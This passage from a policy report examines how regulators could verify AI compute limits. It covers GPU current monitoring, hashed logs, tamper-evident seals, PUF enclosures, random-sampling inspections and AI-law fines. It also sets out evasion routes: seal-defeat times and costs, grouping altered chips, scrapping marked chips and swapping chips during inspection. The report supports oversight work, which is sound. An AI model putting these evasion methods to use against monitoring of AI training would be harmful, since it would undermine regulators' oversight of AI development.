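Kimpson and colleagues measured only A100s and give no limit for a whole data centre. As a rough illustration, if the fractions applied to the company's H100s, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, the company could hide 10^26 operations in about four weeks at 0.41, or in just over six months at 0.059.

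Rapid changes in a GPU's supply current can reveal more about its workload than its total energy use can. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a sensor on a GPU's power supply and trained software to recognise idling and inference (running a finished model). The software flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, and typically did so within three seconds.

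This is encouraging for chips that a developer has declared for inference only, but it doesn't show that current readings could tell one large training run from several small, permitted ones. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also warns that incomplete or corrupt recordings of declared work can undermine the method, so the developer shouldn't control the examples the software learns from.

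### Keeping trade secrets out of the log

Even a short log may contain information that competitors want. The number of linked chips and their running time indicate the size of a model, and the end of a long run suggests a release is coming. Weight snapshots are far more sensitive, because a complete set would contain the model.

Hashing lets the developer commit to this information without revealing it immediately. An outsider can learn almost nothing about billions of weights from their hash. But if an entry contained only the number of linked chips, an outsider could easily find that number by hashing every number from 0 to 99,999 and seeing which hash matched. The chip can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping that number secret until an audit.

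Inspectors don't all need to read the same entries. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine encrypts each entry with a key that depends partly on the entry's type, and the trusted computer can give a reader keys for some types but not others. A regulator could let one auditor see running times and links but not the programs the chips ran.

An audit still requires the developer to reveal some information. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the full logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or giving regulators access after a delay, when the technical details are less valuable. Cankaya and colleagues propose sending the inspector only hashes and checking the underlying data in a separate secure facility. Their design also lets the developer monitor the line that carries the hashes to make sure it carries nothing else.

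With delayed access, the developer must keep the original data, because nobody can reconstruct it from a hash. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so saving all of it every ten days would produce up to 800,000 GB a day across the developer's chips, though the weights alone would take up less. The rule would have to set a retention period and treat unexplained loss of the data as a violation. Otherwise, the developer could delete an incriminating snapshot, and the inspector would have only a valid hash, which proves very little.

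## Tamper-evident seals and enclosures

Signed logs and attestation reports are reliable only if nobody can secretly reach the hardware that produces them. A developer with secret access could steal a chip's signing key. Or it could tap the connection between an AI chip and a separate monitoring processor and feed the processor false data, which the processor would sign with its genuine key. Petrie and Aarne also note that someone with access to the circuit board can make some chips accept unsigned firmware by disturbing their voltage during start-up.

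Physical attacks like these generally begin with someone opening a server. A regulator can't watch every server all the time, but it can fit seals and check them later.

### Labels, loops and fibres

The physicist Roger Johnston led teams that tested seals at two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and later Argonne. Johnston (2006) estimates in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that there are more than 5,000 types of modern seal.

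The simplest seals are straps and wire loops. An inspector threads one through a latch and fastens it, so nobody can open the latch without cutting the seal. At the next visit, the inspector checks that the seal is intact and has the right serial number.

An adhesive label across the edge of a server's lid is even cheaper. It should tear when someone lifts it, and some labels leave the word "VOID" behind. Johnston and Warner studied hundreds of adhesive labels and concluded in *How to Choose and Use Seals* (2012) that they don't generally provide reliable tamper detection. Johnston and Warner consider "VOID" labels largely a gimmick when someone is trying to hide a break-in, but useful for telling honest employees not to open something.

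Some seals have a random pattern that is hard to copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, uses one called COBRA, which closes a loop of cable containing many optical fibres. According to the IAEA, closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. The inspector shines a light through the cable and photographs the resulting pattern, then repeats this at a later visit and compares the two photographs. If someone had cut or replaced the cable, the patterns would differ.

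Electronic seals run on batteries and check themselves for tampering. In one design Johnston describes, the seal regularly sends a pulse of light around a loop of fibre and registers a breach if the pulse doesn't come back. If the seal also had a clock, it could record the time of the breach, which an inspector could compare with the developer's maintenance records.

### Tests at Los Alamos and Argonne

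Johnston's teams spent years trying to defeat seals. To defeat a seal, an attacker must open it and then reseal the container without the usual inspection detecting it, so tearing the seal off doesn't count. In an early round of tests, the researchers took between three seconds and two hours per seal, averaging four minutes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. They had expected the most expensive seals to be the hardest to defeat.

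By 2008 the teams had studied 244 designs from governments and companies, ranging from simple mechanical seals to advanced electronic ones. They defeated all of them. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports 393 different successful attacks, with at least one for each design. The attacker in these tests was one well-practised person using only low-tech methods. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, give the time and money needed:

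| For 244 seal designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each additional attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack time on average. Over half of the designs were used for critical purposes, and 19% were used in nuclear safeguards.

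Suppose the hypothetical company keeps its 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers of eight, each with one seal. At the median time, one person would need about 150 hours, or roughly four working weeks, to defeat every seal. At the mean cost of an additional attack, the materials would come to less than $8,000. Neither figure would deter a company that stood to gain $200 million from hiding a training run.

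Petrie and Aarne accept that some older seals can be broken, but think it would be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips without being detected. Johnston's results suggest that the seals would not be the main difficulty. The company would also have to avoid cameras, keep its staff quiet and get thousands of resealed servers past the inspectors, and a single clumsy repair might reveal the tampering.

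### Training and seal protocols

Even specialists can miss tampering if they don't know what to look for. At a conference on seals in 2006, Johnston's team showed about 70 tamper-detection experts food and drug packages, some of which a student had opened and closed again using simple methods. The experts identified the opened packages no better than chance. These were consumer packages rather than security seals, but the experts knew that some had been opened, while an inspector on a routine visit would not know whether there had been any tampering.

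The team also made counterfeits of ancient clay seals and asked volunteers to spot them. The volunteers got nearly a third of their answers wrong, and they called too many of the seals fake even though they knew that most were genuine. The counterfeits were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals, a difference visible side by side, but the volunteers had no instructions on what to look for.

Based on their test results, Johnston and Warner recommend improving inspections before buying more expensive seals. Argonne reports that 60% of the successful attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures, most often changes to how people install and inspect the seal. Another 27% have feasible countermeasures that are harder or more expensive. The remaining 13% presumably have no practical countermeasure.

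Inspectors need hands-on practice with both crudely and subtly attacked seals. Johnston and Warner recommend comparing each seal side by side with an unused one of the same type, because people are good at such comparisons but poor at remembering exact details. Smelling a seal as it opens can also reveal glue or paint, even if it was applied months earlier. Managers should occasionally slip an attacked seal into an inspector's round and reward the inspector for finding it. They should also make it easy to report suspicions, since front-line staff may hesitate to cause a delay.

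A seal protocol covers everything that happens to a seal from purchase to disposal. Johnston and Warner write that a modest seal with a good protocol can detect tampering well, while a sophisticated seal used poorly will not. Manufacturers shouldn't sell seals with duplicate serial numbers, for example, and somebody must be responsible for each unused seal, because an attacker could practise on spares or use one to replace a broken seal. The database of serial numbers and any electronic seal readers need protection too. Johnston and Warner estimate that 15 seconds with either is typically enough for an attacker to defeat one or many seals.

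For AI chips, the regulator or an independent inspector would have to keep the spare seals, the reference photographs and the seal readers. If the company's own technicians resealed servers after repairs, the company would have a supply of genuine seals and could replace any it broke.

### How the IAEA checks its seals

The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a wire loop whose ends meet inside a small copper and brass cap. The IAEA puts unique markings on the inside surfaces of the cap and base, which are hidden while the seal is closed, and inspectors record the markings before fitting the seal. At a later visit, they replace the seal and take the old one to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and compare the markings with the record.

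This procedure gives specialists time to examine a seal away from the site, but the result arrives late and each check uses up a seal. The agency has therefore developed a replacement that inspectors can check in place. Nuclear Engineering International describes it as made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with a unique pattern etched onto the surface. An inspector reads the pattern with a handheld device that immediately shows whether anyone has tampered with the seal. The IAEA planned to expand use of the new seal from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal cap seals.

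Inspectors typically fit COBRA seals together with metal cap seals, so an attacker has to defeat both. They also use cameras, which they seal to show whether anyone has interfered with them. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and carried out 3,136 inspections and other checks in the field, which took 14,302 days.

The hypothetical company's 12,500 server seals would equal almost half the number that the IAEA verified worldwide that year. A regulator could check only a sample at each visit, and servers in one building are much quicker to reach than nuclear sites in many countries. However, people open servers far more often than nuclear stores, which makes it harder to keep a seal intact. Petrie and Aarne think nuclear seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt to AI hardware, and note that data centres typically have cameras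 already. But the developer controls those cameras, so a regulator would need its own or a way to confirm that nobody had altered the recordings.

### Enclosures that generate a key

A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until somebody inspects it, which gives the attacker time to hide the damage. Johnston and Warner prefer what they call anti-evidence seals. This kind of seal stores a secret when an inspector closes it and erases the secret when someone opens it, so if the secret is still there, nobody has opened the seal. The attacker has no mark to repair and can't restore the secret without knowing it. The researchers built more than 20 types of prototype, one with parts costing about $6. The remaining problems they list include battery life, false alarms, the choice of sensors and a lack of interest from buyers.

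A physically unclonable function (PUF) can apply the same principle to a whole enclosure. A PUF is a circuit that calculates a key from tiny physical irregularities, which differ between devices even if the manufacturer tries to make them identical. Existing PUFs often use irregularities in a chip's memory cells. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the wall of the enclosure instead, which would work roughly as follows:

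1. The manufacturer embeds a mesh of fine conductors in the wall. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties.
2. A circuit inside the enclosure measures the mesh and calculates a private key from the readings.
3. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key.
4. Whenever the device needs the private key, the circuit measures the mesh again.

Suppose four strands of the mesh give readings of 41, 17, 88 and 52, and the circuit hashes these numbers to produce the key. If someone drills through the second strand, its reading falls from 17 to 0 and the hash changes completely. The device can no longer produce the certified key, so its next attestation report fails. The regulator learns that something is wrong without sending anyone to inspect the enclosure. A visually perfect repair wouldn't help the developer unless it also restored the electrical readings.

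The readings must stay stable in normal use. If heat from the chip changed a reading from 17 to 18, the key would change too, so the circuit has to tolerate small variations but still detect a careful intrusion. This is harder around an AI chip, which gets very hot under load and cools when idle.

A PUF doesn't need a battery, unlike sensors that must monitor the enclosure constantly, even when the device is unplugged. But calculating the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. An attacker with specialised equipment might also read the key from the wires and temporary storage it passes through while the device is using it. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody could reach these parts without first destroying the PUF.

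Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be simpler and quicker to build than enclosures that disable the chip, which need a self-destruct mechanism and probably a battery. The regulator would still need a rule for devices that stop reporting, because a device whose key has been destroyed can't sign a report that it has been opened. They propose that each device regularly send a signal that all is well, and that someone investigate when the signal stops.

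### Sealing a chip, a board, a server or a rack

An enclosure could go around a single chip, the circuit board it sits on, a server tray, a rack or even, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an entire data centre. A larger enclosure is usually quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip and can follow the standard dimensions of trays and racks. But one break-in gives access to more chips, and a larger surface has more room for flaws.

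The size also determines how often technicians need to get inside. The table assumes, for illustration, that each chip has a 5% chance per year of a fault that needs hands-on repair, and that faults are independent. It leaves out faults in fans, cables and other parts.

| Enclosure | Number needed for 100,000 chips | Chance that at least one chip inside needs repair within a year | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
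|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,000 | 5% | Can be added early in manufacture; very hard to open without specialised tools | Needs the chip maker's help; data leaving the chip needs encryption |
| Board with one chip | 100,000 | 5% | Also covers the wiring around the chip | Little room for cooling |
| Server with eight chips | 12,500 | 34% | Fits existing equipment more easily | Repairs often require opening it |
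| Rack with 72 chips | About 1,390 | 98% | Few enclosures to inspect | Almost certain to need opening every year |

The smallest enclosures have the advantage that a technician can remove a faulty chip or board without opening its enclosure, which an inspector can then examine intact. A technician repairing a sealed 72-chip rack has to break the seal to reach a faulty chip, and has access to the 71 working chips while the rack is open.

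A regulator could combine the two, using a PUF enclosure to protect the signing key on each board and ordinary seals to show when someone has opened the server. Petrie and Aarne recommend layers of protection because an outer enclosure makes it harder to get tools close to the chip. An attacker would have to defeat both layers to reach the key, while a technician changing a fan would disturb only the outer seal.

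### Heat and repairs

An enclosure around AI chips also has to let out their heat. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and someone could insert tools through the openings that release this heat.

The enclosure wall can sit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat well, which limits what designers can build into it. The enclosure can instead surround the cooling plate too, but then air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air vents with metallised foam that blocks any direct line into the enclosure, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. Radio detection is still at an early stage, since the prototype they cite has been tested only against metal probes.

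Dense systems such as Nvidia's NVL72 rack pump liquid directly to the chips. The pipes could pass through the wall with a similar barrier inside them. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no liquid crosses the boundary. But a leak inside a sealed loop would be hard to repair, and the extra heat exchanger is another part that can fail.

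Repairs are a problem even if the cooling works. At the assumed fault rate, the company would need to make about 5,000 chip repairs a year, or 14 a day. If each one involved opening a sealed server, the company could tamper with the other chips during a genuine repair. An honest technician might also swap a part between two servers to get one working quickly, leaving both with components that don't match the inspector's records.

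A regulator could require the company to log each repair before opening the server, film the work, and keep the broken seal and the removed parts for inspection. Someone from outside the company would have to fit the new seal. Fourteen repairs a day could justify a resident inspector, which would be a small expense compared with the cost of 100,000 chips. After opening a PUF enclosure, the company would need a new enclosure or a newly certified key, and whoever certified it would first have to check that the hardware inside was sound.

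The company could instead seal a rack permanently and leave faulty chips inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. At a 5% annual fault rate, a rack of 72 chips would lose about 13 of them in four years, so the company would have to buy many spares or accept falling performance. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, or 5% to satisfy regulations. A rack that connects its chips through central switches can work around a dead chip fairly easily, but in a grid like the one Google uses, a single failure disrupts the routes between other chips.

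### Retrofits and readiness

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building new protections into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for frontier development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time manufacturers start work. Retrofits could be quicker because they can be added to chips that developers already own. The separate monitoring processor could plug into a spare slot in a server or replace its network card. It would need an enclosure because an add-on is easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip.

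*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version of this hardware in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Work on the enclosure itself seems less advanced. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 monitors a chip by taking detailed power measurements but does not protect it. They listed a tamper-evident enclosure first among four projects for future development. At the time, only four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest FIPS 140 rating, and little was publicly known about how their physical protections worked.

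Ordinary seals are available now, and inspectors could fit them to existing servers within weeks. But a seal can't provide evidence of tampering that happened before it was fitted. A company with advance notice could alter its servers before the inspector seals them. Johnston and Warner recommend checking a container for problems before sealing it. For an AI server, this would include comparing its components with the manufacturer's records and examining some of the components closely. Inspectors could reduce the problem for new chips by sealing them at the factory.

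*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for new hardware. This would show whether chips had left the building, but it wouldn't protect a signing key from someone who opened a server out of the cameras' view.

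Developers may want tamper protection for their own reasons. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, is writing a standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states. It aims to make that level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is dated March 2026.

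The draft would require tamper protection for every part of a chip that handles unencrypted sensitive data, including the memory and the circuits that do the calculations. Chip makers would also have to guard against tampering during design and manufacture. Developers would inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Because these protections have to be in the design before production starts, Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to write them into purchase contracts early. The draft lets each developer choose specific mechanisms based on its own risk assessment.

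If large customers demanded these features, chip makers would have a commercial reason to solve the cooling and packaging problems that also hinder regulators. The most sensitive systems would also sit in closed metal racks, shielded to block electromagnetic signals, which inspectors could seal.

However, the SL5 draft is meant to protect the developer from spies, thieves and disloyal employees. The developer runs the inspections and decides what to do about a broken seal, so a regulator worried about the developer would need its own keys, records and inspectors. Some of the draft's rules would make those inspectors' work harder. The draft bans wireless devices from the most secure areas, which would rule out seals that report by radio, and it requires visitors without the highest internal clearance to have an escort from the developer's staff at all times.

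## Inspection by random sampling

An inspector can't examine 100,000 chips on every visit, but a developer has to tamper with many of them to hide a large training run, so even a small random sample is likely to include an altered chip. The chance of detection depends on what fraction of the chips the developer altered, how many the inspector checks and how well the inspector recognises tampering.

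### Calculating the detection probability

Suppose a developer has altered a fraction f of its chips. If an inspector picks one chip at random, the chance that it is unaltered is 1 − f. The chance that n chips in a row are all unaltered is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

This assumes the inspector might pick the same chip twice. An inspector who never repeats a chip does very slightly better.

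At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, each of the hypothetical company's chips performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in that time therefore needs about 29,000 altered chips, or 29% of the stock. Ten random checks would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.71^10) of finding at least one of them.

The company could use fewer chips if it trained for longer:

| Length of the hidden run | Altered chips | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
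|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 100,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 97% | 9 |
| One year | 7,900 | 56% | 37 |
| Almost eight years | 1,000 | 10% | 299 |

In 100 days, 1,000 altered chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or 3.5% of the threshold. Catching a violation this small with 95% probability takes about 300 checks. Such a violation might still matter if companies worked together. If 29 companies each altered 1,000 chips and could link them, they would reach the threshold in 100 days, and ten checks at any one company would probably find nothing. Shavit suggests treating all the developers as a single large developer. Ten checks at each of the 29 companies, or 290 in total, would have about a 95% chance of finding an altered chip somewhere.

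Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, turns the formula round to find how many checks a regulator needs. If a violation takes M chips out of a stock of N, and the regulator wants a detection probability of p, the number is:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Shavit uses a similar formula for inspecting logs, but also accounts for the chance that a chip used in the run saved no snapshot of the model's weights. If chips save one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% would save none in a month. He estimates that a developer with 100,000 chips would need about 60 inspections a year to give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, the developer would need over 24,000 a year, so random sampling requires few inspections only if the rule is limited to very large runs.

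The checks would be a small burden for the hypothetical company. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 300 checks would take less than four months of one person's time. In rough calculations, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, so the company would lose 0.08% of its yearly computing time to 300 checks.

### Tampering that inspectors miss

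The formula counts an altered chip as found once an inspector has picked it, but the inspector may not notice the tampering. If inspectors recognise a fraction r of altered chips, the probability becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − r × f)^n

With 1,000 altered chips and 300 checks, the detection probability falls from 95% to about 78% if the regulator recognises only half of the altered chips it checks. The regulator would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

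This calculation assumes that each altered chip independently has a 50% chance of being recognised. A company would more likely use one method on all its chips, and inspectors might then recognise either all of them or none. If these two cases are equally likely, 300 checks have a 48% chance of detecting the tampering, and no number of checks can raise that chance above 50%. Researchers have defeated seals easily, so a regulator should take seriously the possibility that inspectors would recognise none of the altered chips.

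Adding a second kind of check would help more than enlarging the sample. The IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures where nuclear material is difficult to verify. For AI chips, an inspector could check 300 seals on site and send ten chips to a laboratory, which might take them apart. If the company had altered 29,000 chips, a laboratory that could recognise the alteration would have a 97% chance of finding it in at least one of the ten. A slow and destructive test is therefore practical for detecting large violations, because it needs so few chips.

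### False alarms and the standard of proof

Seals sometimes look broken even though nobody has tampered with them, perhaps because a technician knocked one or its glue dried out. If this happens to one untampered seal in a thousand, an inspector who checks 300 of them has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

How strongly an alarm indicates a violation depends on how common violations are. Suppose one company in 20 has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, the other 19 are honest, and inspectors recognise every altered chip they check. The inspectors make 300 checks at each company.

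| Seals that look broken | Chance at an honest company | Chance at a violator | Share of such results that come from violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 26% | 96% | 16% |
| At least 2 | 3.7% | 84% | 55% |
| At least 3 | 0.4% | 64% | 90% |

A single broken seal is therefore weak evidence. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, but five out of six companies with at least one alarm would be innocent. Two broken seals would barely meet that standard, and even three would fall short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction.

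The table also assumes that accidental seal failures are independent. A faulty batch of labels or a careless technician could cause a dozen failures in one room, so inspectors should check where the broken seals are and who last worked there before counting each one as separate evidence.

An alarm should lead to further investigation before any penalty. Inspectors could keep the seal for laboratory examination, compare the repair records with the chip's log and draw a second random sample. An honest company would have a 74% chance of passing another 300 checks without an alarm, compared with about 4% for the violator. A laboratory finding that someone lifted and reglued a seal would be much stronger evidence than the count alone.

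The IAEA follows a similar principle. When a seal or camera has a problem, inspectors verify the nuclear material itself, because the problem doesn't necessarily mean that any is missing. An AI inspector can't go back and count past operations, but could examine the signed logs and weight snapshots from the suspect chips. The IAEA also treats evidence of tampering with its equipment, or a refusal to let inspectors in, as a possible anomaly in its own right.

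Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings under an international agreement. Inspectors could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation or demand more intrusive checks in a limited area. They could then require a pause of the computing cluster or impose partial penalties. A domestic regulator could use the same sequence. It could also make undeclared seal-breaking an offence in itself, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what the company trained.

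### Choosing the chips at random

Inspectors must choose the sample themselves, and the developer must not be able to predict it. An inspector who always checks the racks nearest the door will miss tampering at the back. Jin and colleagues' audit system for cloud training likewise keeps the customer's random choice hidden until the audit begins.

Checking whole servers is convenient but makes the sample much weaker if the altered chips are grouped together. Suppose the company fills 125 of its 12,500 servers with its 1,000 altered chips. An inspector who opens 38 random servers examines 304 chips but has only a 32% chance of finding an altered one. To get the 95% chance that the formula gives for 300 checks, the inspector would have to pick each chip separately at random and visit almost 300 servers.

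### Short notice and lasting marks

A company with enough warning could undo its tampering before inspectors arrive. The more chips it has altered, the longer this takes. If restoring a server takes half an hour, restoring the 3,600 servers that hold 29,000 altered chips would take about 1,800 hours of work. With a day's notice, 76 people working without a break could finish in time, but with two hours' notice the company would need about 900 people.

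Nuclear inspections have moved toward shorter notice. Baker reports that the IAEA's original agreements required 24 hours' notice for certain inspections, while states that adopt an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider powers, accept two hours or less. He recommends inspecting AI chips at random times and on short notice too.

Inspecting at short notice does little against tampering that software can reverse in minutes. Sampling detects such an attack only if it leaves a lasting record, for example in a log that the company can't rewrite. If the record disappeared when a 100-day run ended, a single inspection on a random day of the year would have only a 27% chance of falling during the run.

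A company could also get rid of the marked chips. At the 5% annual fault rate assumed earlier, it would replace about 14 chips a day, so it could report 1,000 altered chips as faulty and scrap them within 73 days without exceeding that rate. Inspectors therefore need to include discarded chips in the sample, which requires the company to keep them for a set period.

### Substitution during an inspection

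The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from another site for the duration of an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies. A developer could similarly move unaltered chips into the racks that inspectors have chosen. Shavit would have the inspector first check that the chip's serial number, which is often burned into the hardware, matches the one requested. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the exits and examine anything that leaves. He would also require sites to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them out, so that an operator can't always claim that the requested chip has just left.

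Some requested chips will be missing for honest reasons. If each repair takes a week, about one chip in a thousand is away at any time, and a sample of 300 has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one missing chip. The IAEA's "mailbox declarations" offer a solution. The operator of a nuclear plant sends information about its activities to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, which helps inspectors arrive at short notice. An AI developer could use such a mailbox to declare every repair on the day it begins, so that it would have to name the missing chips before it knew which ones inspectors would request.

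Shavit also suggests taking the chosen chips to a neutral site, which would keep inspectors out of the developer's data centre. Someone could swap the chips on the way, so inspectors would have to control the transport or seal the chips before they leave.

### Checking the inventory

The detection probability applies only to chips on the list that inspectors sample from, so they also have to check that the list is complete.

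Inspectors can draw serial numbers from the developer's list of declared chips and ask to see those chips, which shows whether they are there. They can also pick chips in the building and look for their serial numbers on the list, which may reveal undeclared chips. Baker proposes doing both, as well as counting the chips in server rooms, searching other areas and comparing the building with its declared layout. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes comparing the site's power use with the amount its declared chips should need.

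These methods work only at sites inspectors know about. Baker finds no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But the system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA investigated mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Good inspections at declared sites may have led violators to build elsewhere, since, as Baker and colleagues point out, a rational violator will choose the method least likely to be detected.

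*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, concludes that detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable as the facility needed for a given capability shrinks. Preventing violations at known facilities remains tractable because inspectors there monitor each chip. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hidden site would still need thousands of chips, and a domestic regulator could look for them in sales records, electricity contracts and reports from staff.

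### Goals for quantity and timeliness

A regulator has to decide how large a violation its inspections should catch and how soon. The IAEA defines the size in terms of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive (8 kg for plutonium). The quantity component of its inspection goal for a facility is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity during an accounting period. The timeliness component calls for periodic checks for sudden diversion.

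How often those checks happen depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Under its newer approach, the agency can also require a certain probability of detecting a significant quantity within a given period.

For AI chips, the significant quantity could be the number of chips needed to reach 10^26 FLOP within a chosen time. The timeliness goal would depend on whether the regulator wants to stop a training run or only penalise it afterwards. Shavit's figures are for catching a run within 30 days of its end. He suggests setting the target at a fraction of the threshold and sampling continually to catch a run before it finishes.

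Ten checks a month would often be enough to interrupt the hypothetical company's hidden run. If the company altered 29,000 chips at the start of a 100-day run, the first month's checks would have a 97% chance of finding an altered chip before a third of the run was complete. For a one-year run on 7,900 chips, the chance would be 56% after one month and 92% after three.

Slowing down therefore helps the company less than the earlier table suggests. A one-year run uses fewer chips but faces about 120 checks, and has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing them all. Shavit calculates that stretching out a run improves a developer's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip and that all the chips are on the list.

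### Who could inspect

Ansari rates physical inspection as labour-intensive but deployable now. He also cites a framework for AI auditing whose highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware checks, destructive tests and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's creators do not yet consider that level feasible. A regulator could start counting chips and checking seals well before it could carry out the full programme.

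An inspecting body would first need the legal power to enter the site. The state laws' reporting and disclosure duties don't by themselves let an inspector open a server. In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission request access to a model through software interfaces or other technical means, including its source code. That access could help the Commission evaluate a model the developer has declared, but it doesn't include the right to remove a chip from a rack.

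An American legislature could create such a right. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them. But it allowed warrants without evidence against the particular business, if a neutral plan was used to choose which businesses to inspect. A random sampling plan would fit that reasoning well.

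From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits that bring an outsider into each covered company, but an audit of documents doesn't test whether anyone has opened the servers. To sample chips at random, the auditor would also need access to every declared site, the right to choose chips on the day of the visit and permission to send some to a laboratory. If the audit date were agreed in advance, the developer would have months to prepare. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor might hesitate to ask for more access than the law clearly required.

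California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors. A register could help regulators find auditors and exclude those who break professional rules, but registration doesn't entitle an auditor to enter a data centre. Checking chips also takes different skills from reviewing a company's risk assessments, so a register would be more useful here if it recorded which auditors had trained on deliberately altered seals and hardware.

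The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could turn an auditor away without breaking the law. The companies could still sign contracts that give the auditors physical access at two hours' notice and require them to report any refusal to the government.

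## When profit outweighs the penalty

Random checks could give a regulator about a 95% chance of detecting tampering, provided that inspectors recognise it when they see it. If detection is that likely, whether a compliance-minded developer tampers depends mainly on how the penalty compares with what it would gain. The maximum fines in current AI laws differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Maximum fines in four AI laws

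The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 101*, the text of SB 53 in AGORA, Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

| Law | Maximum fine | Conduct it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breaches; misleading information; refusing access to a model |
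| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing documents or incident reports; certain false statements; breaking the company's own safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Failures to report; false statements |
| Illinois' SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same conduct as in California, and failing to have an independent audit |

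In California and Illinois, these fines apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers also have some reporting duties, but the penalty sections don't mention them. Illinois can charge a further $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or contains false information. A false statement left uncorrected for a year would add $365,000.

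Legislators had considered much larger fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. BillTrack50 lists maximums of $10 million and $30 million for New York's original bill. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the final stakes "modest" and reports that the governor pressed for lower penalties.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the computation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical company's 29-day run on 100,000 chips would cost about $140 million, so the fine could have reached $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one.

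### No separate offence of tampering

None of the four laws makes it an offence to tamper with a chip or its records. They mainly punish a company for what it tells the authorities or fails to tell them.

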